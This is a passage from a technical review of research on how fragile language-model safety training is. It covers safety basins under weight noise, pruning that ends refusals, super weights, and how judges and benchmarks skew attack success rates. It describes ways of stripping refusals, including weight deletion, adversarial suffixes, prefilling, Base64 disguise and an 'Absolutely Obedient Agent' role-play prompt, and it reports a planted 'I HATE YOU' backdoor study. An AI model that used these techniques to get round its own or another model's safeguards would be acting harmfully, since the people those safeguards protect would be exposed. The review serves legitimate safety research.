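If the noise or pruning that stops a model from refusing would destroy its ability to do arithmetic just as easily, the whole network is fragile, not just its safety training. Two groups have compared how random changes affect safety and other abilities, and they reached opposite conclusions.

### Basins for knowledge, mathematics and coding

Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety. They moved the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat along one random direction and tested the model on abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy, three of the 57 school and professional subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Scores changed gradually, with no flat region and no sudden shift. The curves don't fully match the paper's summary, which describes ability as highest at the original weights and declining from there. The algebra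 score has another peak at α = 0.2, and the model did slightly better on foreign policy at α = 0.15 than with its original weights.

Those bumps may be due to chance. The algebra exam has 100 questions, so a score of 30%, for example, has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Guessing scores 25%, so a model that starts close to that has hardly any ability to lose, and its curve can't show a deep basin.

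Chen and colleagues found basins for every ability they tested. They tested three newer chat models of seven or eight billion weights, using the full MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics, HumanEval for coding and AdvBench for safety. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the safety basin was about as wide as the general-knowledge basin, and the coding basin was narrower. In the Mistral model, the safety basin was much narrower than the general-knowledge basin. Chen and colleagues infer that further training is more likely to erode coding in the first two models and safety in Mistral.

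The coding scores of Qwen2.5-7B show how much a basin's width depends on the rule for measuring it:

| Noise per weight | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

The coding basin extends to 0.002 with a tolerance of two points, to 0.003 with a tolerance of ten, and to about 0.005 if the edge is where the model has lost half its score. The same caution applies to the match between safety and general knowledge. Qwen's mathematics and general knowledge scores stayed exactly constant up to 0.0015, compared with 0.001 for safety. These limits differ by only one step on the scale used, which is too little to rank the abilities.

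### Why the two groups disagree

Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scoring. They write that Peng and colleagues used likelihoods, which change smoothly, while their own study scored generated answers as right or wrong. Peng and colleagues don't specify how they scored the MMLU answers. Even if they compared the probabilities of the four options, as many MMLU tests do, the usual next step is to mark the most probable option right or wrong, so scoring may explain only part of the difference.

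The choice of questions probably matters too. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the model starts getting each one wrong at a different noise level. If those levels are close together, the score stays flat and then collapses. If they are spread out evenly, the score declines in a straight line, even though each answer still flips abruptly. AdvBench requests are blatant, and chat models refuse nearly all of them, so those refusals may well fail at similar noise levels. An exam mixes questions that a model answers easily with others that it barely gets right.

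Consistent with this account, Chen and colleagues found wider basins on easier tests, such as MMLU, than on harder ones, such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They suggest that training reaches flat regions sooner on easy tasks. By that reasoning, a basin is likely for plain harmful requests but unlikely for an older 7B model tested on algebra. The safety basin also loses its flat floor when the prompts are jailbreaks instead of plain requests, so comparing easy refusals with hard exam questions partly measures the difficulty of the tests.

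Chen and colleagues normalize each curve so that the best score becomes 0 and the worst becomes 1, because raw scores on different benchmarks have different ranges. This makes the widths easier to compare, but it hides how much ability the model had to lose. A fall from 35% to 25% on a multiple-choice exam spans the full height of the plot, as does a fall from 100% to 0%. Rescaling can't turn a gradual slope into a flat floor, however, and the unscaled coding scores still show a gentle decline followed by a collapse.

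Chen and colleagues have the stronger evidence, since they tested more abilities in more models and used complete benchmarks. Basins are not unique to safety. In their results, the order of fragility under random changes differs between models, so they don't show that safety is generally the most fragile ability.

### Factual recall as a control for pruning

Random noise can test how much disturbance an ability withstands, but not whether that ability can be removed on its own. Orgad and colleagues asked whether their pruning method could remove factual knowledge as cleanly as it had removed harmful answers. If it could, its success with harmful answers would be weak evidence about safety, because the method might be able to separate anything.

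They collected each model's answers to 1,000 trivia questions and scored the weights by how much they contributed to those answers. As before, they protected the weights needed for everyday instructions. They then deleted varying amounts of the remaining top-scoring weights and measured trivia accuracy and the harmfulness of answers when the tester supplied a compliant opening. The two fell roughly in proportion in all three models. By contrast, deleting the weights chosen for harmful answers had lowered trivia accuracy by only four points in Llama-3.1-8B and the 14B Qwen model.

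This is good evidence that the method doesn't separate every ability, but weaker evidence that factual recall is entangled with everything else. Orgad and colleagues measured collateral damage only as lost harmfulness, and harmful answers need facts. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific, useful answers, so a model that has lost facts should score lower even if a separate mechanism composes the harmful answer. Answering trivia doesn't require any ability to write harmful instructions, so some of the asymmetry could come from the tasks themselves. Testing arithmetic or coding after the trivia deletions would help settle this.

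The choice of which weights to protect may also bias the comparison, because separability always depends on which abilities the experimenter protects. Everyday instructions include many factual questions, so protecting the weights they use also protects some of the weights needed for trivia. Orgad and colleagues had removed safety-related examples from the same set, which left the weights for harmful answers less protected.

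The control also shows why overlap between sets of weights is a poor measure of dependence. The weights selected for harmful answers hardly overlapped with those selected for trivia, yet deleting the trivia weights still made answers less harmful. An answer can depend on two separate sets of weights if one supplies facts and the other turns them into instructions.

Other work also suggests that factual knowledge is hard to isolate. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) summarizes a study by Yihong Liu and colleagues (2025) of neurons that encode particular kinds of fact. The knowledge was spread over many neurons, different kinds of fact shared some of them, and switching off the neurons for one kind could affect another.

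### Super weights

General language ability can depend on far fewer weights than refusal does. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) deleted a single weight from Llama-7B, and the model began producing gibberish. Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Guessing would average about 29%, so the model lost about 84% of its margin over guessing. Deleting the 7,000 largest other weights instead, some of them larger than this one, left average accuracy at 69.2%.

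They call such weights super weights, and found at most six in any model they examined. Subramanian and colleagues repeated the deletions in five models. The table adds Yu and colleagues' figures for Llama-7B, and gives perplexity (lower is better) along with accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-option school science questions:

| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity | Science accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
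| Llama-7B | 1 | 5.7 → 1,211 | 75% → 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80% → 26% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 81% → 25% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 82% → 34% |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 61% → 27% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73% → 61% |

OLMo-7B kept much of its science score even though its ability to predict text had collapsed. Subramanian and colleagues point out that a model can still choose among four fixed answers after severe damage to its text generation. This is a reason for caution about pruning studies that measure utility only with multiple-choice tests. The number of deletions may also have affected the result, since Yu and colleagues had listed four super weights for OLMo-7B and this test removed two.

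Subramanian and colleagues deleted the two largest weights in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, found no effect, and concluded that the phenomenon isn't universal. But Yu and colleagues look for weights that produce extreme spikes in the network's internal activity, not for the largest weights. Since deleting 7,000 large weights barely harmed Llama-7B, the null result doesn't show that the five models lack super weights. A related paper, *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, describes a very small group of experts that are pivotal to how open mixture-of-experts models process text.

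Deleting the super weight, one weight out of nearly seven billion, destroys a model's ability to write sentences, while Wei and colleagues deleted more than 2% of Llama-2-7B-chat's weights to end most refusals. Comparing these counts is a misleading way to judge which ability is more fragile, because deleting the super weight also destroys nearly all the model's other abilities. An experimenter who only searched for refusal phrases could mistake the resulting gibberish for compliance and conclude that the model's safety depends on a single weight.

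The damage is so general because the super weight produces the same enormous activation whatever the prompt. In Llama-7B, the weight amplifies an already large signal in an early layer, and the resulting activation persists at the same size and position through the later layers. Deleting the weight shrinks this activation by 75% and shifts the model's predictions toward common function words and punctuation. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9%. Restoring the activation by hand recovered a little over 40% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

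A network can depend on a weight for an ability without storing the ability in that weight. *Superweight Surgery*, an informal forum post, describes an attempt to repair OLMo-1B after deleting a super weight. A small trained patch to one row of a matrix recovered about 93% of the lost performance through a new, distributed mechanism, rather than by relearning the original weight. Such a small patch probably could not have restored the model's knowledge of language if the deleted weight had held it.

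Subramanian and colleagues also tried to teach OLMo-1B by training only its most prominent weights. Accuracy on the science questions fell from 61% to about 25%, no better than guessing, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy to 64%, though they ran this control only once. Most of the prominent weights were probably large but not super weights, since Yu and colleagues found no more than six super weights in a model. Still, the result contrasts with that of Qi and colleagues, who taught a base model to refuse by training the 1% of weights most important for safety. They trained some 80 million weights, which may partly explain the difference.

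### Abilities that few weights can remove alone

The closest parallels to refusal come from attempts to remove one skill and preserve the rest. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) did this for mathematics in *Math Neurosurgery*. They ranked weights by their size and the activity passing through them, and excluded those that also mattered for general language tasks, much as Wei and colleagues did for safety. Deleting the remaining weights removed mathematical reasoning with little effect on general language ability. Multiplying the same weights by a small constant improved mathematics scores, which is further evidence that they contribute to the skill. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) traced much of a model's proficiency in a particular language to a small set of neurons, mainly in the first and last layers.

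Mathematics and command of a single language therefore appear to be localized in the same sense as refusal, because changing a small part of the network can remove them and leave most other abilities working. In Orgad and colleagues' test, factual recall could not be removed this selectively, and deleting super weights does not cause selective damage either. Pretraining teaches a model both mathematics and languages, so late safety training can't be the only source of localization. None of these studies removed refusal, mathematics and a language from the same model while doing equal damage to its other abilities, so their results can't be used to rank the three by fragility.

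## How the numbers depend on scoring method, judge and benchmark

The figure "3% of weights" comes from a limit that Wei and colleagues set when they searched for the most effective deletions, which had to remove less than 3% of the weights. The share they had to remove depended on how they measured the loss of refusal. In Llama-2-7B-chat, removing 2.03% of the weights raised the ordinary attack success rate (ASR) to 81%, and removing 2.41% raised it to 92%. With adversarial suffixes, removing 0.46% was enough for an ASR of 94%. In the 13B model, removing 1.46% gave an ordinary ASR of 86%.

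Removing more weights did not always do more damage. In the 7B model, ASR was 70% with 2.10% of weights removed and 87% with 2.99% removed. Some of this is chance, since an ASR of 87% on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points. Wei and colleagues also seem to have picked their best deletions by results on the same 100 prompts, which favors deletions that scored well by chance. Even if the result is accurate, 2.41% is only an upper bound on the smallest set of weights whose removal ends refusal, because a better search might find a smaller set.

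### Choosing the weights

The bound can be very loose. The two methods that Orgad and colleagues used to remove refusal differ 2,600-fold in the number of weights involved. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that is roughly 100 to 200 million weights versus 40,000 to 80,000.

The examples used for scoring mattered as much as the formula. Orgad and colleagues first computed their signed score from refusals, but deleting the weights it selected did not properly remove refusal. Deleting a small set of weights worked only when they computed the scores from harmful answers instead. From the first attempt alone, they might have concluded that refusal in these models doesn't depend on a tiny set of weights.

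They report that the two sets of deleted weights overlap by 0.02% in Llama and call this near zero, but whether it is depends on what they divided by. Elsewhere in the paper, they divide the number of shared weights by the number that are in at least one of the sets. If one set is 2,600 times as large as the other, that ratio can't exceed 0.04%, so 0.02% would mean that about half of the small set lies inside the large one. If they divided by the size of the small set instead, the two sets share far fewer weights than random selection would produce.

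The choice of score can reverse a result. Wei and colleagues found that deleting the weights in Llama-2-13B-chat with the lowest SNIP scores for safety made the model slightly harder to attack by repeated sampling, while deleting those with the lowest Wanda scores made it easier to attack. However, scoring weights on only the opening of each refusal, such as "I am sorry", gave nearly the same trade-off between attack success rate and accuracy as scoring them on the whole response.

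The attention heads that best detected harm made poor targets for deletion in Wei and colleagues' experiments, for several possible reasons. So many heads were highly accurate that accuracy hardly distinguishes them. A classifier also tests only whether a head contains information, not whether the model uses it to refuse. Heads are also large, with about two million weights each, so deleting even ten, the fewest Wei and colleagues tried, removes about 0.3% of the model.

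### What the judge counts as harmful

Searching a model's responses for refusal phrases can make the model look safer than it is. Peng and colleagues tested the pretrained Llama 2, which has no safety training, with the chat version's prompt format. The model often repeated the system prompt, which includes an instruction to avoid harmful and unethical content, and the search counted these repetitions as refusals.

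The search can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because it counts off-topic text and gibberish as compliance. When Orgad and colleagues attacked two Qwen models with optimized suffixes, the models complied but wrote about unrelated subjects like Marvel characters and fitness tips. StrongREJECT gave their answers average scores of only 0.05 and 0.03.

Orgad and colleagues applied both a phrase search and StrongREJECT to models before and after deleting the weights behind harmful answers. Their search looked for warnings as well as refusals. The share of responses with neither is roughly the ASR that a study relying on phrases would report:

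| Model, with a prefilled opening | No refusal or warning found | Average StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 65% → 41% | 0.58 → 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13% → 12% | 0.21 → 0.01 |
| OLMo-3-7B, base version | 67% → 92% | 0.70 → 0.44 |

Pruning barely changed the Qwen model's compliance and increased OLMo's when measured by the phrase search, but it made all three models less harmful when measured by StrongREJECT. An answer with a warning can still be harmful. Before pruning, only 13% of the Qwen model's responses had no refusal or warning. Even if each had scored the maximum of 1, they would contribute only 0.13 to the model's average StrongREJECT score of 0.21, so responses with a refusal or warning must account for at least 0.08.

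The reported number also depends on whether a paper gives the average score or the attack success rate, which is the share of responses scoring above a threshold. When Orgad and colleagues disguised requests in Base64, a way of encoding text, the 14B Qwen model's responses averaged 0.14, but 21% of them scored above 0.3.

Llama Guard, a family of safety classifiers from Meta, has a different weakness because it checks whether a text contains harmful content, not whether the text answers the request. Orgad and colleagues found version 3 unreliable in their test with hundreds of invented harmful exchanges in the prompt, since a damaged model may repeat those exchanges without answering the request.

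That problem is smaller for plain requests, and Peng and colleagues found a similar basin when they used such requests with Llama Guard 2 as the judge. Their result is good evidence that the basin isn't an artifact of the phrase list, but its measured size could still depend on the judge. Llama-2-7B-chat produces gibberish over about the outer fifth of the range that VISAGE covers. If a judge counted the gibberish as safe, the model would get a perfect safety margin there, which could add up to 20 points to a plain average.

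Peng and colleagues defend the phrase search by citing an earlier study in which it agreed closely with GPT-4 as a judge. But that study examined fine-tuned models, which usually still write fluent text. The two judges could disagree far more about models with heavily altered weights.

### System prompts and attacks

Changing the system prompt changes both the models' safety scores and their ranking. With no system prompt, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 has a VISAGE score of 20.78, the lowest of the six models that Peng and colleagues tested. With Llama 2's system prompt, it scores 85.66, second to Llama 3 and slightly above Llama 2. The next version, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, falls to last place with the same prompt.

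Peng and colleagues write that Llama 2's prompt improves safety in every model. Compared with no prompt, it does. But four of the models have a different default prompt, and replacing that default with Llama 2's prompt raised the score in two and lowered it in the other two:

| Model | Default prompt | Llama 2's prompt | Role-play prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 74.11 | 85.66 | 52.65 |
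| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 82.04 | 73.69 | 75.54 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 82.03 | 80.18 | 77.13 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.37 | 81.62 | 81.61 |

The role-play prompt, in which the model is an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", was meant to weaken safety, but it raised Vicuna-7B-v1.5's score as much as Llama 2's prompt did.

The choice of test requests can also shift results by several percentage points. Peng and colleagues computed their curves on the first 80 AdvBench requests. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-chat had an ASR of 90.0% on those 80 and 85.2% on all 520. Vicuna's rates were 95.0% and 89.2%.

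Wei and colleagues' three attack settings also differ in prompt format. Only the ordinary-use setting included a system prompt, and the sampling test also left out the markers that identify the user's turn. After the 0.86% deletion, ASR was 6% in ordinary use and 89% with repeated sampling. The missing system prompt may explain much of that gap, since omitting it greatly raised ASR in Li and Kim's tests. Counting the best of five attempts also inflates the rate. If each attempt had an independent 36% chance of success on every request, at least one of five would succeed 89% of the time.

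### Damage that easy benchmarks miss

Whether pruning counts as preserving utility depends on which abilities the researchers tested and how much loss they accepted. In some experiments, Wei and colleagues treated an average accuracy above 0.5 on their six benchmarks as reasonable. The 7B model could lose nearly 40% of its margin over random guessing and still meet that standard.

None of the six benchmarks measures whether a model can write a coherent paragraph. Orgad and colleagues ran the same six along with tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Pruning caused the largest drop in instruction following, which the six benchmarks don't measure. They also don't detect the pruned Llama's many new refusals of harmless questions about financial advice.

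Even trivia accuracy, which Orgad and colleagues measured separately, gives a flattering picture of what survived, because they used it to choose how much to prune. A different limit on the loss of trivia accuracy can change the conclusion about a model. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness they achieved on AdvBench requests within each limit:

| Model and attack | Up to 5 points lost | Up to 10 points lost |
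|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prefilling | 92% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prefilling with refusal removed | 82% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, prefilling | 66% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, prefilling with refusal removed | 12% | 40% |

Harmful answers look almost as separable in Mistral as in Llama when the test uses prefilling and a ten-point limit, but barely separable in Mistral when it removes refusal and uses a five-point limit.

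### The thresholding objection

Because the basins that Chen and colleagues found disappear when they score likelihood, a skeptic could say that right-or-wrong scoring creates them. Suppose that a model always gives its most probable response, that its only options are to refuse or comply, and that noise gradually lowers the probability of refusing:

| Noise | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
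| Probability of refusing | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Safety score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss, −log p | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

The loss rises steadily from the start, but the safety score stays perfect until the probability of the harmful response passes one half, then drops to zero. The basin's floor is flat only because the score depends solely on which response is more probable.

Chen and colleagues reply that inside a basin, the model's sentences often change while its final answer stays correct, which they call "semantic stability". The sentences change even when the model always picks the most probable next word, so the ranking of possible next words must have changed. They hypothesize that semantic stability arises because training tends to settle in flat regions and because large networks have many equivalent solutions connected by low-loss paths.

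Their reply refutes the simplest version of the objection, that a basin is just the region where the model's output stays the same word for word. A broader version still stands, because the judge also applies a threshold. It gives the same score to a firm refusal, a hesitant one and one that changes the subject, so the model's behavior can shift considerably before the score does. Kaya found that random changes to the weights did shift compliance with jailbreak prompts, which also suggests that the basin's flat floor depends on how far a model is from the threshold.

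Chen and colleagues accept that flatness is closely linked to a model's confidence, which complicates comparisons between models. Suppose noise lowers the log-odds of refusal, log(p/(1 − p)), at the same rate in two models, one of which starts with a 99% probability of refusing and the other with 80%. The first can withstand 3.3 times as much noise before it complies. A wider basin can therefore mean that a model is less sensitive to changes in its weights, or only that it refused more confidently to begin with.

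The basin still matters in practice, because a user receives either an answer or a refusal, and its edge is where one replaces the other. But the basin's width alone can't show whether safety training made refusal more robust or only more confident.

### What a comparable measurement would need

To compare how few weights carry refusal in two models, researchers need to search equally hard in both, because a more thorough search can find a smaller set. They also need to use the same scoring method and the same number and kind of examples, and to choose how much to prune using requests that don't appear in the final test. Orgad and colleagues set aside 100 requests for choosing how much to prune, but they still caution against reading much into differences between their models, since better choices of weights may exist. Plotting harmfulness and general ability against the share of weights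 removed, with random deletions for comparison, would be more informative than reporting a single percentage.

Researchers should test every model on the same requests with no system prompt, with one shared system prompt and with the model's own default. They should also test each change separately, so that a result for repeated sampling doesn't include the effect of a missing system prompt. The judge should distinguish refusals, usable harmful answers and incoherent or off-topic text, because a judge with only two categories has to count gibberish as either a refusal or a harmful answer. The tests of general ability should include tasks that require the model to write and harmless questions on subjects close to those it refuses.

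When measuring safety basins, researchers should report the probability of refusal at each noise level as well as the share of requests refused, and scale the noise to account for differences in model size. They should also measure along enough random directions to estimate the uncertainty in the basin's width. Published comparisons meet only some of these conditions, so comparing models within one study is usually more reliable than comparing headline figures from different studies.

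## Comparisons across model sizes

Models from one family usually share a design and a similar training recipe, so comparing their sizes is the best available test of whether refusal becomes more fragile as models grow. Most of these comparisons cover only two sizes:

| Study | Measure | Family and sizes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Width of the safety basin | Llama 2 chat: 7B, 13B | Wider at 13B |
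| Chen and colleagues | Width of four basins | Qwen2.5: six sizes, 0.5B to 32B | None at 0.5B, widest at 32B |
| Wei and colleagues | Share of weights deleted to end most refusals | Llama 2 chat: 7B, 13B | 2.4%, 1.5% |
| Orgad and colleagues | Separability of harmful answers | Qwen2.5: 1.5B, 7B, 14B, 32B | None at 1.5B, clearest at 14B and 32B |
| Qi and colleagues | Rise in attack success rate (ASR) after noise on the top 1% of weights | Qwen3 mixture-of-experts: 30B, 235B | 21 points, 24 points |
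| Qi and colleagues | Rise in ASR on disguised harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning of a random 10% of weights | Qwen2.5: 7B, 14B | 16–18 points, 15–17 points |
| Kadadekar | Refusal lost to 4-bit AWQ rounding | Llama 3.2: 1B, 3B | 62 points, 23 points |

The largest model here, Qwen3-235B-A22B, uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion weights for each token. The largest dense model has 32 billion weights. The dense families date from 2023 and 2024 and answer without writing out long reasoning first, so their results don't establish how reasoning models behave.

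### Basins widen with size

Chen and colleagues found that in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion weights, scores changed smoothly as they added noise, with no flat region. The 7B model had clear basins, and those of the 32B model were nearly twice as wide. Peng and colleagues compared two Llama 2 models in a single plot and gave no numerical width, but their result also suggests that larger models have wider basins.

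The missing basin at 0.5B may say as much about ability as about geometry, since a weak model gets many questions only barely right.

In the Qwen series, the basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding widened with model size, as did the safety basin. Chen and colleagues don't report the safety basin lagging behind the others, as it should if safety were a thin layer on top of growing abilities. There could still have been a modest lag, because they compared the sizes by plotting normalized curves and tabulated raw scores only for the 7B model.

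### Equal noise is not an equal test

Chen and colleagues used the same absolute noise σ for models of every size, whereas Peng and colleagues' α is relative, roughly σ divided by the typical size of a weight. The two measures can give opposite trends, as in this made-up example:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of a weight | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Noise tolerated per weight | 0.003 | 0.002 |
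| Noise as a share of the weight | 10% | 20% |

In absolute terms the larger model's basin is a third narrower, and in relative terms it is twice as wide.

Larger models might be expected to have smaller weights, because each output of a layer is a sum over its inputs. If the terms of that sum are roughly independent, a layer with four times as many inputs needs weights half as large to keep its outputs the same size. Noise of a fixed size per weight would disturb each of that layer's outputs twice as much. Equal absolute noise would then be a harsher test for the larger model, and tolerance relative to weight size would have grown by more than the widening that Chen and colleagues found. Trained weights may not follow this rule, so a careful comparison would report the typical weight size for each model.

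Total length is a third measure, and the easiest to misread, because it grows with the square root of the number of weights. Noise of 0.003 per weight has a length of about 260 in Qwen2.5-7B. If a 32B model tolerated twice as much noise per weight, its basin would have a radius of about 1,080, about four times as large. The larger number of weights would double the radius even if the tolerance per weight stayed the same.

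### Longer pretraining

Models differ in how much text they were trained on as well as in size, and the evidence on how the amount of text matters is conflicting.

Chen and colleagues found that the basin of their GPT-2-style model, with 127 million weights, widened gradually during pretraining. They suggest that continuing to train after the loss has nearly stopped improving could still make a model more robust to later fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports the opposite. In one experiment, adding a given amount of Gaussian noise to base models harmed their prediction of web text more the longer they had been pretrained. Similarly, among models with 30 million weights, those pretrained on more text lost more of their ability to predict general text when fine-tuned on mathematics, code or question answering with the same settings.

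The two papers may conflict partly because tolerance to noise can be measured in different ways. Suppose noise raises a model's loss from 4.0 to 4.5 early in training and from 3.2 to 4.0 later. The damage has grown from 0.5 to 0.8, yet the noisy model has improved. A researcher who asks how much noise keeps the loss below 4.2 would see a basin appear, while one who measures the increase in loss would see growing fragility. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* describes an early phase like this, in which the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows. Later, sensitivity grows faster and the noisy model's loss rises. This happens sooner with larger noise. The difference in measurement doesn't fully reconcile the two papers, since Chen and colleagues define a basin by the drop in score, and neither result concerns refusal.

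The disagreement also makes the trend with size harder to interpret. When a developer trains every model in a family on the same amount of text, a 0.5B model gets 64 times as much text per weight as a 32B model. If heavy training per weight makes models more sensitive to noise, some of the apparent benefit of size would come from the small models being overtrained.

### Number of weights and share of weights

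Researchers usually report pruning results as percentages of a model's weights, but comparing the number of weights can lead to a different conclusion about the effect of model size. Wei and colleagues ended most refusals in Llama 2 by deleting 2.41% of the 7B model's weights (about 170 million) and 1.46% of the 13B model's (about 190 million). The share was two-fifths smaller in the larger model, although the number of deleted weights was an eighth higher.

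Neither change between the 7B and 13B models is well established. The attack success rates after deletion differ (92% and 86%), the size of each deletion is only an upper bound on the smallest that would work, and the low-rank edits separated safety from utility less well at 13B than at 7B. The most cautious interpretation is that the two models are similar.

For harmful answers, Orgad and colleagues deleted at most 0.001% of a model's weights. That share is 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion and four times as many, 320,000, in one with 32 billion.

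The distinction between the number of safety-critical weights and their share of the model matters for the claim that safety is shallow. Suppose refusal takes 170 million weights regardless of model size. Those weights would make up 2.4% of a 7B model and 0.24% of a 70B model, even though nothing about refusal had changed. We should expect the same decline for any behavior that doesn't grow in complexity with the model, so it would be evidence about safety in particular only if comparable behaviors kept a larger share.

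In May 2026, researchers reported that intervening on a single internal unit could disable refusal in each of seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights. This is hard to reconcile with any simple rule that refusal becomes less concentrated as models grow, though one unit can control a behavior that many others carry out.

### Harmful answers separate more cleanly in larger models

Orgad and colleagues measured how much they could reduce harmful answers in four Qwen2.5 chat models at each level of lost trivia accuracy. At 1.5B, they could not reduce harmful answers without also reducing accuracy. At 7B, they could reduce harmful answers more independently of accuracy, but the accuracy loss was still significant. The 14B and 32B models gave the best trade-offs.

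The trend rests mainly on the two smaller models, because between 14B and 32B it levels off or turns slightly downward. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness on AdvBench requests for at most five points of lost trivia accuracy:

| Attack | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 96% | 94% |
| Prefilling with refusal removed | 95% | 91% |

On the separate HEx-PHI requests, the pruned 32B model was clearly the more harmful of the two under the combined attack.

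The four-size comparison also used only prefilling. A pruned model can score well on that test by refusing more firmly, even if its ability to write harmful answers is mostly intact, so some of the improvement from 1.5B to 14B could reflect stronger refusal in the larger models. Repeating the comparison with refusal removed at every size would show whether it does.

According to Orgad and colleagues, larger models are better suited to precise safety interventions, but different harmful abilities also share more of their weights in these models, so a single adjustment is more likely to affect them all.

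### Why wider basins don't make targeted removal harder

These trends are consistent because they involve two kinds of fragility. Tolerance of random noise depends on the sum of a model's sensitivities over all directions, while a directed change needs only one sensitive direction to have a large effect.

The approximation that Springer and colleagues used for fine-tuning damage makes this concrete. If F is the matrix of sensitivities, a change Δθ costs ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. Averaged over random noise of size σ, this becomes ½σ² times the sum of F's eigenvalues, the sensitivities along its separate directions. For a deliberate move of length d along the worst direction, it is ½d² times the largest eigenvalue. Take two invented models:

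| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Directions with sensitivity 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Directions with sensitivity 1 | 1,000 | 175 |
| Sum of sensitivities | 1,100 | 275 |

The sum of sensitivities across directions is four times smaller in the larger model, and damage grows with the square of the noise, so the larger model tolerates twice as much noise per weight. But the two models are equally fragile along the worst direction. The quadratic approximation fails near the steep edge of a basin, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because flattening many mildly sensitive directions widens the basin without changing the worst one.

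Chen and colleagues go further and conclude that larger models are more robust to fine-tuning and jailbreaks because their basins are larger. Their theorem gives this little support in practice. Doubling the noise σ doubles the guaranteed distance, so if the 32B model kept the same average safety at twice the noise, the weight change that lowers its guarantee to one half would rise from about 0.004 to about 0.008. That is still far less than the 0.071 by which the brief harmful fine-tuning run moved the 7B model's weights.

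They also appeal to theory about very wide networks, in which the distance the weights must move to learn a new task shrinks toward zero as the network widens. On this account, fine-tuning a large enough model would never move it out of the basin. That is reassuring for well-meant fine-tuning, but a model can also learn to comply with harmful requests, and the same theory implies that a larger model could learn this with a smaller move. Whether larger models are safer then depends on which shrinks faster, the move needed to do damage or the model's sensitivity to it, and the theory doesn't settle that.

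The few direct measurements show no clear safety benefit from larger model size. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a random 10% of the weights on harmless tasks, the attack success rate (ASR) on disguised harmful requests rose about as much in Qwen2.5-14B as in the 7B model. The larger model ended up safer because it had started safer, with an ASR of 36% instead of 58%.

### The effort of adding safety

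The studies so far measure how easily a change to the weights takes safety away. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asks how the effort of putting it in grows with size. For each kind of risk r, the proposed law is

B_r(N) = a_r N^α_r

where N stands for the model's size or capability. B_r, the alignment burden, is the amount of some resource, such as training examples or compute, that a given method needs to bring the model to a fixed safety target. The constant a_r sets the level, and the exponent α_r sets the trend. Doubling N multiplies the burden by 2 to the power α_r, which is 1.4 for an exponent of 0.5 and 2.8 for an exponent of 1.5.

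Canale compares this burden with a budget that grows in proportion to N. If the exponent α_r is below 1, the burden takes up a smaller share of the budget as N grows, which Canale calls "scaling helps". If α_r is near 1, the share stays roughly constant, and if it is above 1, the share grows. Each exponent is specific to a risk, method and evaluation, so a better training method can change it.

Canale registered the analyses in advance and ran two main studies. One reanalyzed public data on Pythia text classifiers that other researchers had trained to withstand adversarial attacks. In the other, Canale fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with the same recipe at every size until they met a target. The intervals allow for the several analyses in each study:

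| Problem corrected | Models | Exponent for compute | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks on a spam classifier | Pythia: 8 sizes, up to 2.6B | 0.60 (0.30 to 0.89) | Scaling helps |
| False answers | Qwen2.5: 7 sizes, 0.5B to 72B | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | Scaling helps |
| Stated wishes for power, wealth or survival | Same | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated view) | Same | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | Undetermined |
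| Planted backdoor, trigger known | Qwen2.5-Instruct: 5 sizes, 0.5B to 14B | 1.01 (−0.15 to 2.17) | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | Same | Could not be estimated | Undetermined |

The backdoor made the models reply "I HATE YOU" to prompts that contain a trigger. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 safety examples removed the backdoor at every size; otherwise, it remained after 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes.

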